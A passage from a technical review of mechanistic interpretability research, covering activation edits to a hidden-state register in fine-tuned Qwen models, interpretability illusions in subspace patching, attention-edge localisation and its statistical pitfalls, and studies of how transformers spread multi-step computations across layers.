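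In the main tests, the researchers supplied the correct states up to the edit. They also let the Qwen models write their own traces and kept only those that were correct through the edited token, which left 46% of the traces in Q8 and 77% in D8. Register agreement in D8 was 0.90, about as high as in the main tests. In Q8 it fell to 0.66 (95% interval 0.60 to 0.72), below the 0.70 threshold the researchers had set in advance. The move-swap score in Q8 dropped from 0.57 to 0.26 but remained above zero.

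The final answer agreed with the edited state on 72% of these items in Q8 and 85% in D8. In D8, each of the next three hidden bits also followed the edited state about 86% of the time. This persistence adds less evidence than the first step does, because once the model has written a next state based on the edit, it can continue from that text without using the edited activation again. When *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) replaced a number in a model's written working, for example, later steps changed to match, and often the final answer did too. The first step after the register edit tests something different, because the printed letter still gives the original value.

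### Edits that work through unused directions

An edit can also produce the right answer through a part of the model that plays no role in its normal computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a small network that copies a number. It turns the input $x$ into three hidden values and then into an output:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

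Only $h_3$ carries the number to the output, because the output doesn't depend on $h_1$, and $h_2$ is always zero in normal use. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the activation from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The two runs differ by 4 in $h_1$, so the patch adds 2 to both $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. A successful patch should give exactly this output, but $h_3$ still holds 1.

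They found the same effect in GPT-2 small, in sentences with two names. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it produces the desired answer. The direction was supposed to carry whether the repeated name came first or second. They trained one direction in the residual stream and another inside the MLP block of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The figures give the reduction in the logit difference:

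| Location | Whole activation | Learned direction | Direction without the part that its readers ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the MLP block that had a large effect when patched, even though patching the whole block had a slight opposite effect. They could find such a direction even after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, the direction's effect remained after they removed the part that doesn't affect later computation. They therefore recommend working in the residual stream and checking a direction's role in the computation as well as its effect on the output.

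Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such effects as facts about how networks spread information over many neurons, and argue that the test for illusions also rejects sound directions. In the small network, they remove the ignored part of the $h_3$ direction, and the patched output falls from 5 to 1.8. But this figure depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. At unit length, as in the definition of a subspace patch, the output is 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5, so the test can't distinguish the two in this network.

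Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues reply, in effect, that a single component rarely decides the answer, but that three components with an effect of this size would decide it.

The register edit raises the same concern even though it uses averages instead of a trained direction. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that adding a difference of averages can also produce activations unlike any that the model produces itself. The unusual part may be harmless because it lies in directions that later layers ignore, or it may activate a pathway that the model never normally uses. An edit that activates such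 a pathway can still show that a researcher can control the answer, but not that the model normally computes it this way.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured the risk by planting hidden pathways in four language models that were inactive on all normal prompts. On a pronoun task, when the pathways pushed individual neurons out of their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes came mainly through the pathways. They also checked whether successful edits in unmodified models depended on neurons outside their normal range. At most 0.2% of the successful edits based on differences of averages did, and none did in Qwen2.5-7B. However, the check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Measuring how far the edited activation was from normal ones did not reliably identify the bad edits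 either.

Two choices by Shih and colleagues reduce this risk. They calculated $U$ from averages instead of training it to change the answer, so no search could favour a hidden pathway. They also edited the residual stream, which all later computation at that token has to pass through. Later tokens can still read the original value from earlier layers, which may be one reason the model sometimes follows the printed letter.

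*Whose Effect Is It?* recommends comparing any partial edit with copying the whole activation from the other run. The effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up roughly to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. Training that rewards a larger effect tends to select such parts. Shih and colleagues made a similar comparison by replacing the whole activation with the average for the counterfactual state. They report that this was no stronger than the rank-16 edit but give no figure, so the partial edit could still have been considerably stronger. Copying the activation from a single real occurrence gives better evidence, because the model produced that activation itself. This worked as well as the constructed edit, so the effect probably doesn't depend on averaging.

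The other controls don't address this concern. The move-swap control rules out a fixed answer, but an edit that acts through a normally unused pathway into the normal update would still pass. The random-direction control shows that the choice of direction matters, but not that the model normally uses the chosen direction. A direct check would adapt Liu and Chen's method by holding later neurons within the ranges they have in normal runs that end in the same hidden bit, then measuring whether the model still follows the edited state. It could detect a pathway that drives single neurons out of range, but it would usually miss one that works through unusual combinations of neuron values.

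## One edge in one task, four in another

The register tests showed that the fine-tuned model applies the next move to an edited hidden bit. To do that, it has to pass the bit from the token that states it to the position where it predicts the next one. Shih and colleagues searched both their Qwen models for the attention edges that carry the bit. They attributed the transfer to a single edge in Q8 and to a fixed set of four in D8.

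They scored a cut by the share of Counterfactual Update Selectivity (CUS) that it removed. CUS is how much more often the model continues from the edited state than from the original one, so the score is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{CUS}_{\text{intact}} - \text{CUS}_{\text{cut}}}{\text{CUS}_{\text{intact}}}$$

with the edit in place in both runs.

### The rule and the candidates

Shih and colleagues chose their cutoffs before scoring. They attribute the effect to a single edge if cutting it reduces CUS by at least 80%. If no single edge meets that cutoff, they cut a fixed set of edges together. A reduction of at least 70% then counts as strong localisation, and one between 40% and 70% as partial.

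A large reduction in CUS is not enough, because a model that guesses has a CUS of 0, so a cut that destroyed the whole computation would also reduce CUS by 100%. The rule therefore adds three checks. The first is a matched control, which cuts the corresponding edge from the token for the visible part of the state and should remove no more than 20% of CUS. The second is restoration, which puts the missing contribution back, using its value from the edited run, and should recover at least 70% of the loss. The third makes the cut in a run without any edit, where the model should still predict the right next bit, though this check has no numerical cutoff.

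The search covered 38 candidates in layers 12 to 27. The edit enters just before layer 12, so no earlier layer can carry it. Thirty-two candidates were attention edges into the position where the model predicts the next hidden bit. The other six were bands of low-rank adapters (the small weight additions trained during fine-tuning), grouped across neighbouring layers. The researchers cut each candidate alone and ranked them by how much CUS fell.

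### The layer-22 edge in Q8

In Q8 one candidate stood far above the rest: the layer-22 edge from the current hidden bit to the position that predicts the next one. Shih and colleagues tested it on two independent samples of 400 items, which they call splits:

| Measurement | Split 1 | Split 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CUS with the edge intact | 0.595 | 0.525 |
| CUS with the edge cut | 0.035 | −0.050 |
| CUS with the control edge cut instead | 0.59 | 0.53 |
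| CUS after restoration | 0.595 | 0.525 |
| Reduction from the cut | 94% | 110% |
| Right next bit with the edge cut and no edit | 82% | 79% |

The next-best candidate removed 0.090 on the first split and 0.110 on the second, or 15% and 21% of CUS. The gap is too wide to result from choosing the largest of 38 noisy estimates.

A reduction of 110% looks impossible, but CUS can fall below zero. On the second split, the calculation is

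$$\frac{0.525 - (-0.050)}{0.525} = 1.095$$

A CUS of −0.050 means that the model followed the edited state on 47.5% of items and the original state on 52.5%. With 400 items, random guessing would give a CUS with a standard error of about 0.05, so 0.035 and −0.050 are both compatible with guessing. The 110% is therefore no stronger a result than the 94%.

The edge passes the rule, but restoration is less convincing evidence than the matched control. The control is useful because masking any edge pushes attention onto other positions, and masking the control edge had no effect. Restoring the edge returned CUS to exactly its original value on both splits, and on all ten splits in D8, which suggests that it simply recreated the uncut run. If so, the check shows that the code works but provides little evidence about the mechanism.

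"One edge" is also a fairly coarse unit. Each candidate edge connects two positions in a whole layer, which in this model has 28 attention heads. The result narrows the update down to a layer and a pair of positions, but several heads may contribute to it.

### Freezing a route in D8

The layer-22 edge was again the strongest candidate in D8, but cutting it lowered CUS only from 0.825 to 0.625, a 24% reduction (the average on later splits was about 27%). This would not count as a single-edge result under any cutoff near 80%.

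Shih and colleagues then assembled a route of four edges, all leading to the position that predicts the next bit. Three start at the current hidden bit, in layers 22, 23 and 25. The fourth starts at the move token, in layer 19. On one of the splits that they used for choosing the route, they cut the edges cumulatively:

| Edges cut | CUS | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.825 | – |
| Layer 22, hidden bit | 0.625 | 24.2% |
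| + layer 19, move | 0.575 | 30.3% |
| + layer 25, hidden bit | 0.555 | 32.7% |
| + layer 23, hidden bit | 0.265 | 67.9% |

There are 35,960 ways to choose four edges from 32, so a set that scores well on one sample may do so partly by chance. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeated circuit searches on resampled data to measure how unstable such choices can be, and the searches returned different circuits. Circuits from bootstrap samples (random redraws of the same prompts) also reproduced the model's behaviour less faithfully than circuits from the other resampling schemes.

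To guard against this, Shih and colleagues fixed the number of splits at ten in advance. They chose the route using the scan and two of the splits, and did not add, remove or reorder any edges after that. The average reduction was 69.7% on the two selection splits and 68.4% on the eight held-out ones, so selection inflated the estimate very little. Over all ten splits, the average was 68.7%, with a 95% interval from 66.9% to 70.4%.

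One control cut edges from the visible part of the state, and the other cut edges into a different destination. Neither lowered CUS by more than 5% on any split.

This is good evidence that these four edges matter to the edited update on new prompts. But freezing a route tests only whether its effect persists, not whether a new search, run from scratch on the new splits, would choose the same four edges. The interval also accounts only for variation in which prompts were drawn, not for variation between training runs, because all ten splits come from the same trained model.

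By the rule, the route counts as partial, just short of strong. The ten splits ranged from 62.8% to 73.3%, with four above 70%, so a team that had run only one split could have reported either verdict. Nothing in the model changes at 70%, so the average and its interval are more informative than the label. To their credit, Shih and colleagues kept the cutoff and reported the weaker verdict.

Fixing a cutoff in advance stops researchers from adjusting it to suit the result, but it does not make their other choices less arbitrary. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) lists eight choices that go into finding a circuit, including the ablation, the metric, the prompt wording and the size threshold. In one model on one task, defensible combinations of these choices produced substantially different circuits, though the circuits agreed with one another more than random circuits of the same size did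 (an instability of 0.27, compared with 0.42). The Q8 and D8 verdicts on single edges, at 94% and 24%, would be the same under almost any cutoff, but a different kind of cut, such as setting values to zero instead of masking attention, might change them.

Nearly a third of CUS remains after the cut in D8. The model still follows the edited state on about 62% of items and the original on 38%. The remaining effect could pass through edges that were on the list but not in the route, since 28 of the 32 attention edges were still open. The trace format offers a way to check. Each state consists of two letters, and the model predicts the next hidden bit at the visible letter just after the edited one. If no other token separates those two letters, the edited value has no intermediate position to pass through, so all of its influence on this prediction has to cross directly in one of layers 12 to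 27. Cutting all of those direct edges together would then show the most that cutting any route could remove.

### Shares that depend on the order of cutting

In the cumulative cuts, layer 23 looks like the most important edge in D8, but this depends heavily on its having been cut last. Adding it raised the reduction from 33% to 68%, a larger gain than the other three edges had achieved together.

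On the held-out splits, Shih and colleagues measured each edge in two ways. They cut it alone, and they cut the other three while leaving it in place. The second measurement gives the leave-one-out drop, which is how much less the route removes without that edge:

| Edge | CUS removed when cut alone | Leave-one-out drop |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, hidden bit | 0.212 | 0.346 |
| Layer 19, move | 0.113 | 0.021 |
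| Layer 25, hidden bit | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| Layer 23, hidden bit | 0.069 | 0.258 |
| All four together | 0.532 | – |

Layer 23 has the smallest effect alone and the second-largest leave-one-out drop. Layer 19 goes the other way: it ranks second alone, but adds almost nothing once the other three are cut. (The separate effects add up to 0.472, so the four edges together do slightly more damage than the sum of their parts.)

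From these figures, one can work out what two different orders of cutting would have shown. If layer 22 comes first and layer 23 last, the first cut removes 0.212. Cutting all but layer 23 removes 0.532 − 0.258 = 0.274, so layers 19 and 25 add 0.062 between them and layer 23 adds the remaining 0.258. The reverse order gives a different account of the same four edges:

| Order of cutting | Credited to layer 22 | Credited to layers 19 and 25 | Credited to layer 23 |
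|---|---|---|---|
| 22, then 19 and 25, then 23 | 0.212 (40%) | 0.062 (12%) | 0.258 (48%) |
| 23, then 19 and 25, then 22 | 0.346 (65%) | 0.117 (22%) | 0.069 (13%) |

Both rows add up to 0.532, and neither is more correct than the other. The share of the route's effect that layer 23 carries, whether 48% or 13%, is meaningful only if we also state which edges had already been cut. Averaging over all 24 orders, which gives the Shapley value from game theory, would assign each edge a single number, but it would require cutting every pair of edges and would hide the dependence that makes this route interesting.

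The order problem affects the search as well as the description. Suppose a researcher had limited the route to three edges and kept the three with the largest separate effects, in layers 22, 19 and 25. Cutting them together removes 0.274, about 35% of CUS on the held-out splits, which is below the 40% cutoff for partial localisation. Replacing the layer 19 edge with the one in layer 23 raises the total to 0.511, or 66%. The researcher would have concluded that no small set explains the update, even though a different three edges give nearly the whole four-edge result.

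Cutting edges one at a time is therefore a reasonable way to find candidates but a poor way to choose among them. Cutting all 496 pairs of attention edges might have shown immediately that layers 22 and 23 matter together. It might also show that these two account for nearly all of the effect, which is unclear from the published cuts.

### A thousand random routes

To test whether any four edges into the same position could produce the two-thirds reduction, Shih and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of four from the 32 attention edges on their list and cut each set. The median set removed 0.055 of CUS, and 95% of the sets removed less than 0.254. The frozen route removed 0.532, at the 99.6th percentile of the random sets.

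They also tried a stricter comparison in which every random set, like the route, had three edges from the hidden bit and one from the move. The median rose to 0.093 and the 95th percentile to 0.336, but the route was still at the 99th percentile.

These comparisons are more demanding than many in the literature because all the random edges end at the position that matters. In a graph of tens of thousands of edges, most randomly chosen edges have very little effect. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100. This shows that the circuits aren't arbitrary, but it hardly separates good circuits from mediocre ones.

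The result can also depend on whether the random sets may include edges from the route under test. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tried both versions of the test on four circuits that researchers had found in transformers. When they drew the random sets only from edges outside the circuit, removing the circuit did significantly more damage than removing a random set in all four cases. When they drew the sets from the whole model, a circuit for completing Python documentation no longer passed. The first version tests whether the remaining edges matter as much as the circuit, while the second tests whether the circuit is better than most random sets.

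Shih and colleagues seem to have run the second version, since they drew from all the attention edges on their list. About 43% of such sets would share at least one edge with the route, and about 1% would contain both the layer-22 and layer-23 edges from the hidden bit. This overlap makes the route's high rank more impressive, but the test doesn't show how much damage the other 28 edges could do by themselves. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of how models count items in long texts, uses the other design, with random sets of attention heads that exclude the selected heads and take the same number from each layer. Matching the layers would also make sense in D8, where all four edges lie between layers 19 and 25. A random set from layers 12 to 15 may have little effect because it is early, regardless of what information it carries.

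At least one random set did much better than the route. It removed 1.022 of CUS, more than the model's average CUS of 0.776 on the held-out splits. CUS must therefore have fallen to about −0.25, with the model following the original state on roughly 62% of items. General damage could not easily have caused this, since guessing would only lower CUS to 0. It seems more likely that these four edges carried more of the edited value than the frozen route does, and that the original value still arrived some other way.

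Shih and colleagues claim that the route is unusually strong and has passed its controls, but not that it is the strongest. It is less clear how many sets are stronger, because the 99.6th percentile implies about four in 1,000, while their figure caption mentions only one. At these rates, between 36 and 144 of the 35,960 possible sets would remove more than the route does. Some may be small variations on the frozen route, with the layer-19 edge replaced by a more useful one.

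The size of the damage also doesn't reliably show which set is the real one. Shi and colleagues found that corrupting the known circuit for the sentence with two names hurt GPT-2 small more than corrupting the entire model did, and the same was true of the circuit for completing a span of years. The effect disappeared when they used zeros instead of values from matched prompts. A set that beats the frozen route on CUS would therefore still have to pass the same controls before replacing that route.

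### A small register and a spread-out route

In both groups the edit needs only one or two of the residual stream's 3,584 dimensions. The model reads this value mostly in one place in Q8, but in D8 at least three layers read it, even though it is so compact.

The number of dimensions a register uses to store the bit does not determine how many edges read it, because every later layer can read the same direction at that token. A researcher who finds a one-dimensional register knows where an edit might work, but has no reason yet to expect that cutting one edge would stop the update.

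The complexity of the rule does not predict how spread out the route is either. The route is more spread out in D8 than in Q8, even though D8 has fewer operations to learn. The four moves in Q8 are four different operations, but in D8, T and Z are the same operation under two names, which leaves three.

This difference may come from the algebra of the two groups, or it may be an accident of training. Shih and colleagues localised the update in only one fine-tuned model per group, and did not repeat the search in Mistral-7B. Li and colleagues found that models trained on the same task of tracking reshuffled objects learn one of two mechanisms. If fine-tuning on the same group can also produce different mechanisms, a second Q8 model might use several edges and a second D8 model only one. Repeating the fine-tuning and the search with a few random seeds for each group would show whether the difference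 comes from the tasks or is particular to these two models.

### What the edges carry when nothing is edited

The rule requires the model to behave normally after the cut, and Shih and colleagues report that it does. With the layer-22 edge cut and no edit, the Q8 model predicts the next bit correctly on 82% and 79% of items. With the four-edge route cut, the D8 model is correct on 88%. Shih and colleagues take these results as a sign that the cuts affect the edited update specifically, without breaking the model.

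The paper doesn't give the model's accuracy without the cut alongside these figures, but its random edits provide an estimate. After a random edit, the model followed the counterfactual state only about 2% of the time, so it was presumably right on about 98% of items. By that estimate, cutting the Q8 edge raises the error rate from 2% to around 20%. "Intact" therefore overstates the result, though the model's accuracy is still well above the 50% it would get by guessing.

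The figures also suggest that an edge that is nearly decisive for an edited bit is much less so for an unedited one. On the scale that CUS uses, right answers minus wrong ones, accuracies of 82% and 79% are 0.64 and 0.58. Even if the uncut model were perfect, the cut would have removed only 36% and 42% of its ordinary preference for the right answer, compared with 94% and 110% of CUS. The edge would therefore fail the 80% test on ordinary runs.

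The likely explanation is that unedited runs have other routes to the answer, though this is an inference and not a finding of the paper. The layers before the edit can read the printed letter. The model could also work out the hidden bit again from the full list of moves in the prompt and the earlier states in the trace, and other layers can read the bit from the same token. Without an edit, these sources agree, so the model can lose one and usually still be right. After an edit, some supply the new value and some the old. The figures do not show whether the other routes contribute all the time or only once the edge is gone.

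This also casts doubt on the 94% itself. If the edge were the only way for the edit to reach the prediction, cutting it would make an edited run behave like an unedited run with the same cut. The model would then follow the original state on about 82% of items, and CUS would be −0.64. Instead it was 0.035, so the edit was still having an effect. One can see how large that effect is by comparing how often the model gives the bit that follows from the counterfactual state:

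| Group | Uncut, no edit | Uncut, edit | Cut, no edit | Cut, edit | Share of the edit's effect that survives the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8, split 1 | about 2% | 80% | 18% | 52% | about 43% |
| Q8, split 2 | about 2% | 76% | 21% | 48% | about 36% |
| D8, ten splits | about 2% | 89% | 12% | 62% | about 58% |

In the first row, the edit raises the figure by 78 points when the edge is intact and by 34 when it is cut. The reduction in CUS doesn't show this because it is calculated as if a CUS of zero meant no effect. A CUS of zero means the model is evenly divided between the two states, while an unedited model has a CUS of about −0.96.

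The table probably overstates what survives, because a model's answer is easier to change once the model has become less certain. In log odds, which do not flatten out near certainty, the surviving share is about 24% to 30% in Q8 and 42% in D8. Both calculations assume the 2% figure and that the ordinary runs used comparable items, but both put the Q8 edge below the 80% line. That edge is still by far the strongest candidate, and Q8 is still more concentrated than D8, but "most of the edit's effect passes through this edge" fits the figures better than "the update runs through this edge".

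An edit can also reach the output by a route that the model hardly uses otherwise. *Whose Effect Is It?* mapped this in six small models by patching thousands of combinations of layer and sentence region. At 4,300 of them, a trained direction changed the answer although copying the whole state had no significant positive effect. Holding the later attention weights at their original values removed 75% of the combined effect at those places, so much of it happened through attention. A trained direction can make a later token attend more to the edited one, even when the head reads none of the natural difference between the two runs.

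Edits based on a difference of averages, like the one Shih and colleagues used, were much more reliable. On all but one set of tasks, their combined effect was 0.88 times that of copying the whole state. An artefact of this kind is therefore less likely in Q8 and D8, but two further experiments could test for it. One would copy the whole activation from a single real occurrence of the counterfactual state, cut the layer-22 edge, and measure whether the loss is as large as before. The other would leave the edge open but hold its attention weights at their unedited values. If the edit still worked, the edge would be carrying the new bit; otherwise, the edit would depend on changing how strongly the model attends to that token.

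## How a multi-step computation spreads over layers and positions

The D8 model spread its update over several edges, even though each update was a single step from a written state. When a model has to apply many operations without writing anything down, the algorithm may need many edges, and then no search could reduce the computation to one edge.

Li and colleagues examined which algorithms transformers use to track the order of objects that are repeatedly reshuffled. Their models read 100 reshufflings of three or five objects and had to give the order after each one. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, a small model with 12 layers.

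### Four ways to combine the moves

Three cards start in the order ABC. Move L swaps the left two cards and move R swaps the right two. After the eight moves L R L R L L R L, the order is BCA. Li and colleagues describe four ways a transformer could compute the final order.

The sequential algorithm keeps the current order and applies one move per layer. If $h_{t,l}$ is what position $t$ holds after layer $l$, and $m_t$ is the move at that position, then

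$$h_{t,\,t-1} = h_{t-1,\,t-2}\; m_t$$

with earlier moves written on the left. Eight moves take seven layers and 100 moves take 99, so a model with 12 layers would run out of layers after 13 moves.

The parallel algorithm takes the same number of layers however many moves there are. With three cards, a model only needs two running totals: whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even, and how far the cards have rotated. A position can add up totals like these from all earlier tokens at once. A similar shortcut works for the hidden bit in Q8 and D8, because the bit depends only on how often each move occurs and on how many pairs have a T or Z after a Q or W. But with five objects, the number of layers has to grow with the logarithm of the number of moves.

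The associative algorithm combines neighbouring moves first, then neighbouring pairs, then blocks of four:

$$h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\;l-1}\; h_{t,\,l-1}$$

This works because the grouping doesn't affect the result: $m_1 m_2 m_3 m_4 = (m_1 m_2)(m_3 m_4)$. One hundred moves take only seven layers.

The parity-associative algorithm computes in the first few layers whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, and works out the rest associatively. The example has an even number of swaps, eight, so the possible orders are ABC, BCA and CAB. The associative part then determines which of these three is correct.

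### Eight moves in three layers

This is how the associative algorithm handles the example. The last column shows what each block of moves would do to cards in the order ABC:

| Layer | Position | Moves combined | ABC becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1–2 (L R) | BCA |
| 1 | 4 | 3–4 (L R) | BCA |
| 1 | 6 | 5–6 (L L) | ABC |
| 1 | 8 | 7–8 (R L) | CAB |
| 2 | 4 | 1–4 | CAB |
| 2 | 8 | 5–8 | CAB |
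| 3 | 8 | 1–8 | BCA |

Each row uses one attention edge, from the end of the left block to the end of the right block. That makes four edges in layer 1, two in layer 2 and one in layer 3, or seven in total. The sequential algorithm also uses seven edges, but it needs seven layers. The last position reads only from position 7 in the sequential algorithm, but from positions 7, 6 and 4 in the associative one.

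Li and colleagues' models also had to give the order after every earlier move. This raises the number of edges in the associative algorithm to 17 for eight moves (7, 6 and 4 in the three layers) and to 573 for 100 moves.

In such a model, the result of a single-edge test depends on which move the corrupted prompt changes. The effect of move 1 travels from position 1 to 2, from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 8, and corrupting any of these three edges passes on the whole change. The effect of move 7 travels only from position 7 to 8. The edge from 4 to 8 carries nothing about moves 5 to 8, but a researcher who always changed move 1 would find that corrupting this edge had the full effect, and might wrongly conclude that the model updates the order of the cards through it.

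Most of the blocks in the table are also not states. After layer 1, position 6 holds the fact that moves 5 and 6 cancel out, which doesn't specify where the cards are. By layer 3, position 6 does hold the order after move 6, because the model has to report it, and a probe could read it there. But position 8 never uses that order, so editing it would change the reported order after move 6 but not the final answer.

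### Prefix patching

To tell the algorithms apart, Li and colleagues changed the first move and then restored the clean activations at every position up to a chosen one, at a chosen layer. They call this prefix patching. The shortest prefix that brings back the clean answer shows how far the effect of the first move has travelled by that layer. For eight moves, the algorithms predict these prefix lengths:

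| Algorithm | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Parallel, if layer 2 does all the work | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Associative | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The parity-associative algorithm predicts a mixture of two patterns, depending on whether the clean and corrupted sequences have the same parity. If they do, the pattern is the same as for the associative algorithm. If the parities differ, the last position picks up the wrong parity early on. Restoring a shorter prefix after that brings back the rest of the information but not the parity, so the model recovers only part of its preference for the clean answer.

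In the trained models, the necessary prefix grew exponentially with depth. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential algorithm or the fully parallel one. Some models matched the associative pattern and others the parity-associative one, even when they differed only in the order of the training data. The attention patterns supported this division. The parity-associative models had early heads that attended more to odd moves than to even ones at up to 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In the associative models, no head did so at more than 6% of the lengths.

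Li and colleagues point out that a matching pattern is necessary for an algorithm but doesn't prove that the model uses it. The strongest attention links in an associative model formed a tree, but with redundant and crossing edges. The researchers suspect these are several overlapping trees, which would make sense in a model that has to output every intermediate order.

They also set single positions to zero. In the early layers, deleting almost any position did serious damage. In later layers the important positions were further apart, and near the output no single deletion mattered much. Someone who ran this test only near the output would therefore miss the large effects a few layers earlier.

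### One step at a time

With a written trace, the model doesn't need all this depth, because each new state depends only on the last state and the next move, which are both already in the text. One edge from each would be enough, however long the sequence is. The task therefore doesn't require the D8 model's wider route.

Some models also work step by step without writing the steps out. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on problems such as "a=4+6, d=a+5, c=1+d", with all arithmetic modulo 23. The model had to give the final value immediately. It learned to solve problems of up to five steps perfectly, and got 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems right.

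They changed the first number and patched small blocks of the residual stream, two layers by two tokens at a time. The effect appeared at the end of each step and moved along a diagonal, with later steps in deeper layers. Li and colleagues did not find this sequential pattern, which is possible here because there are far fewer steps than in a sequence of 100 moves.

To check what these places stored, Lin and colleagues changed the numbers in the first two steps without changing the second result. For example, "a=4+1, d=a+10" still makes d equal to 15. The patching effect faded after the second step when d stayed the same, but continued when d changed. The activations at the end of that step therefore carry the value of d and not just the numbers that produced it. Each step was six tokens long, and limiting attention to a window of six tokens reduced the model's accuracy to zero. Accuracy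 recovered quickly with slightly wider windows, which let a token attend to the end of the previous step.

A chain like this spreads over many layers, but its edges are in series, so breaking any one of them stops the computation. A single-edge test would work well here, finding one of several decisive edges. Parallel edges, like those in the D8 route, are harder to test this way.

When Lin and colleagues shuffled the order of the equations in training, the model no longer solved problems step by step. On five-step problems in the original order, it got 92% right if no variable came after a minus sign, 20% if one did, and 3% if four did. They infer that it adds up the numbers with the signs in front of them. This works for "b=a-3" but fails for "b=3-a", where the minus sign reverses the sign of everything in a. Such a model can send each number straight to the answer along its own edge, with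 no intermediate result for a researcher to edit. On easy problems, its answers look the same as the stepwise model's.

Even models that work in steps can arrange those steps differently. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) studies two looped transformers, which apply the same three layers repeatedly. The task is to start at one entity in a graph and follow a list of relations to another. One model keeps the current entity at the position where it will give the answer and reads the next relation into that position on each loop. The other passes the current entity along the list, from one relation's position to the next.

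In the second model, Liang and colleagues inserted the state from a prompt with a different starting entity but the same relations. They did this at the fifth position on 64 problems with 14 relations, three more than in training. The final answer followed the inserted entity in 73.4% of cases. In both models, an attention edge between two particular positions serves only a small part of the computation. But the loops reuse the same heads, so a component edge scored over all positions could look decisive for the whole thing. (The two models also differ in details such as masking, so the comparison doesn't show why they learned different arrangements.)

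An edge can also be necessary for an update without carrying the state. In the first model, each relation's activation includes a cue for whether the model has already used that relation. When Liang and colleagues replaced the activation of the 14th relation with its "used" version, the model took that step correctly only 9.4% of the time. Adding the "not yet used" cue restored this to 93.8%.

### Readable values that the output does not use

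Probes can suggest a step-by-step computation that the tested edges do not carry. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three 10-layer transformers to find one digit of a number in another base. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, the answer is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For example, 255 in base 16 has the digit 15 at positions 0 and 1. The formula suggests an order of steps: compute $B^D$, divide $N$ by it, round down, then take the remainder. The models were right on 99.83% of new combinations of number and base.

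Linear probes found the intermediate values where the formula suggests they would be. At the token for $D$, which comes after $N$ and $B$ in the prompt, the probes recovered $B^D$ almost perfectly at layer 0 ($R^2$ of 1.00) and $N/B^D$ nearly as well at layer 2 (0.96). Predicting the same values directly from $N$, $B$ and $D$ gave only 0.25 and 0.50. But the probes also did well on untrained networks, sometimes nearly as well as on trained ones. A value that a probe can recover may therefore come from the architecture and the data format rather than from anything the model learned to compute.

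Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions take from the $D$ token. They kept the original prompt but gave the outputs the keys and values of that token from another prompt, in all ten layers. If the outputs read $N/B^D$ there, changing either $N$ or $B$ in the other prompt should change the answer:

| What differed in the other prompt | Kept the original answer | Gave the other prompt's answer |
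|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The digit position is the only information the outputs take from this token that affects the answer. When the quotient was wrong, not one answer changed. The outputs also receive $N$ and $B$ directly, so they could be ignoring a quotient that contradicts those values, but a model that normally used the quotient would probably make at least some mistakes when it was wrong.

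A search for a sparse circuit gave similar evidence. The circuit kept about 20% of the candidate attention edges and 93.4% accuracy, and $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach its outputs mostly by separate routes. Darade and Thorat show that the tested route does not transmit the intermediate values that the probes found at its source. They do not claim that the model never follows the formula, since the output positions could still do the arithmetic themselves.

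The route from the $D$ token is spread over several layers. Masking it in layer 0 had no effect, but masking it in layers 0 and 1 lowered accuracy to 73%, and masking it in all ten layers lowered accuracy to 32%. Masking layers 2 to 9 left accuracy at 91%, and adding layer 1 lowered it to 35%. The measured effect of layer 1 therefore depends on the order of masking, with a drop of 27 percentage points in one order and 56 in the other. The shares in the D8 route have the same problem. Replacing the keys and values in layer 1 alone produced the other prompt's answer in 68% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for the whole route.

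### Several paths to one fact

Recalling a fact can also take several layers, even though nothing in the text changes and the model has no multi-step update to make. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers that have to process a name before the model can recall a fact about it. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

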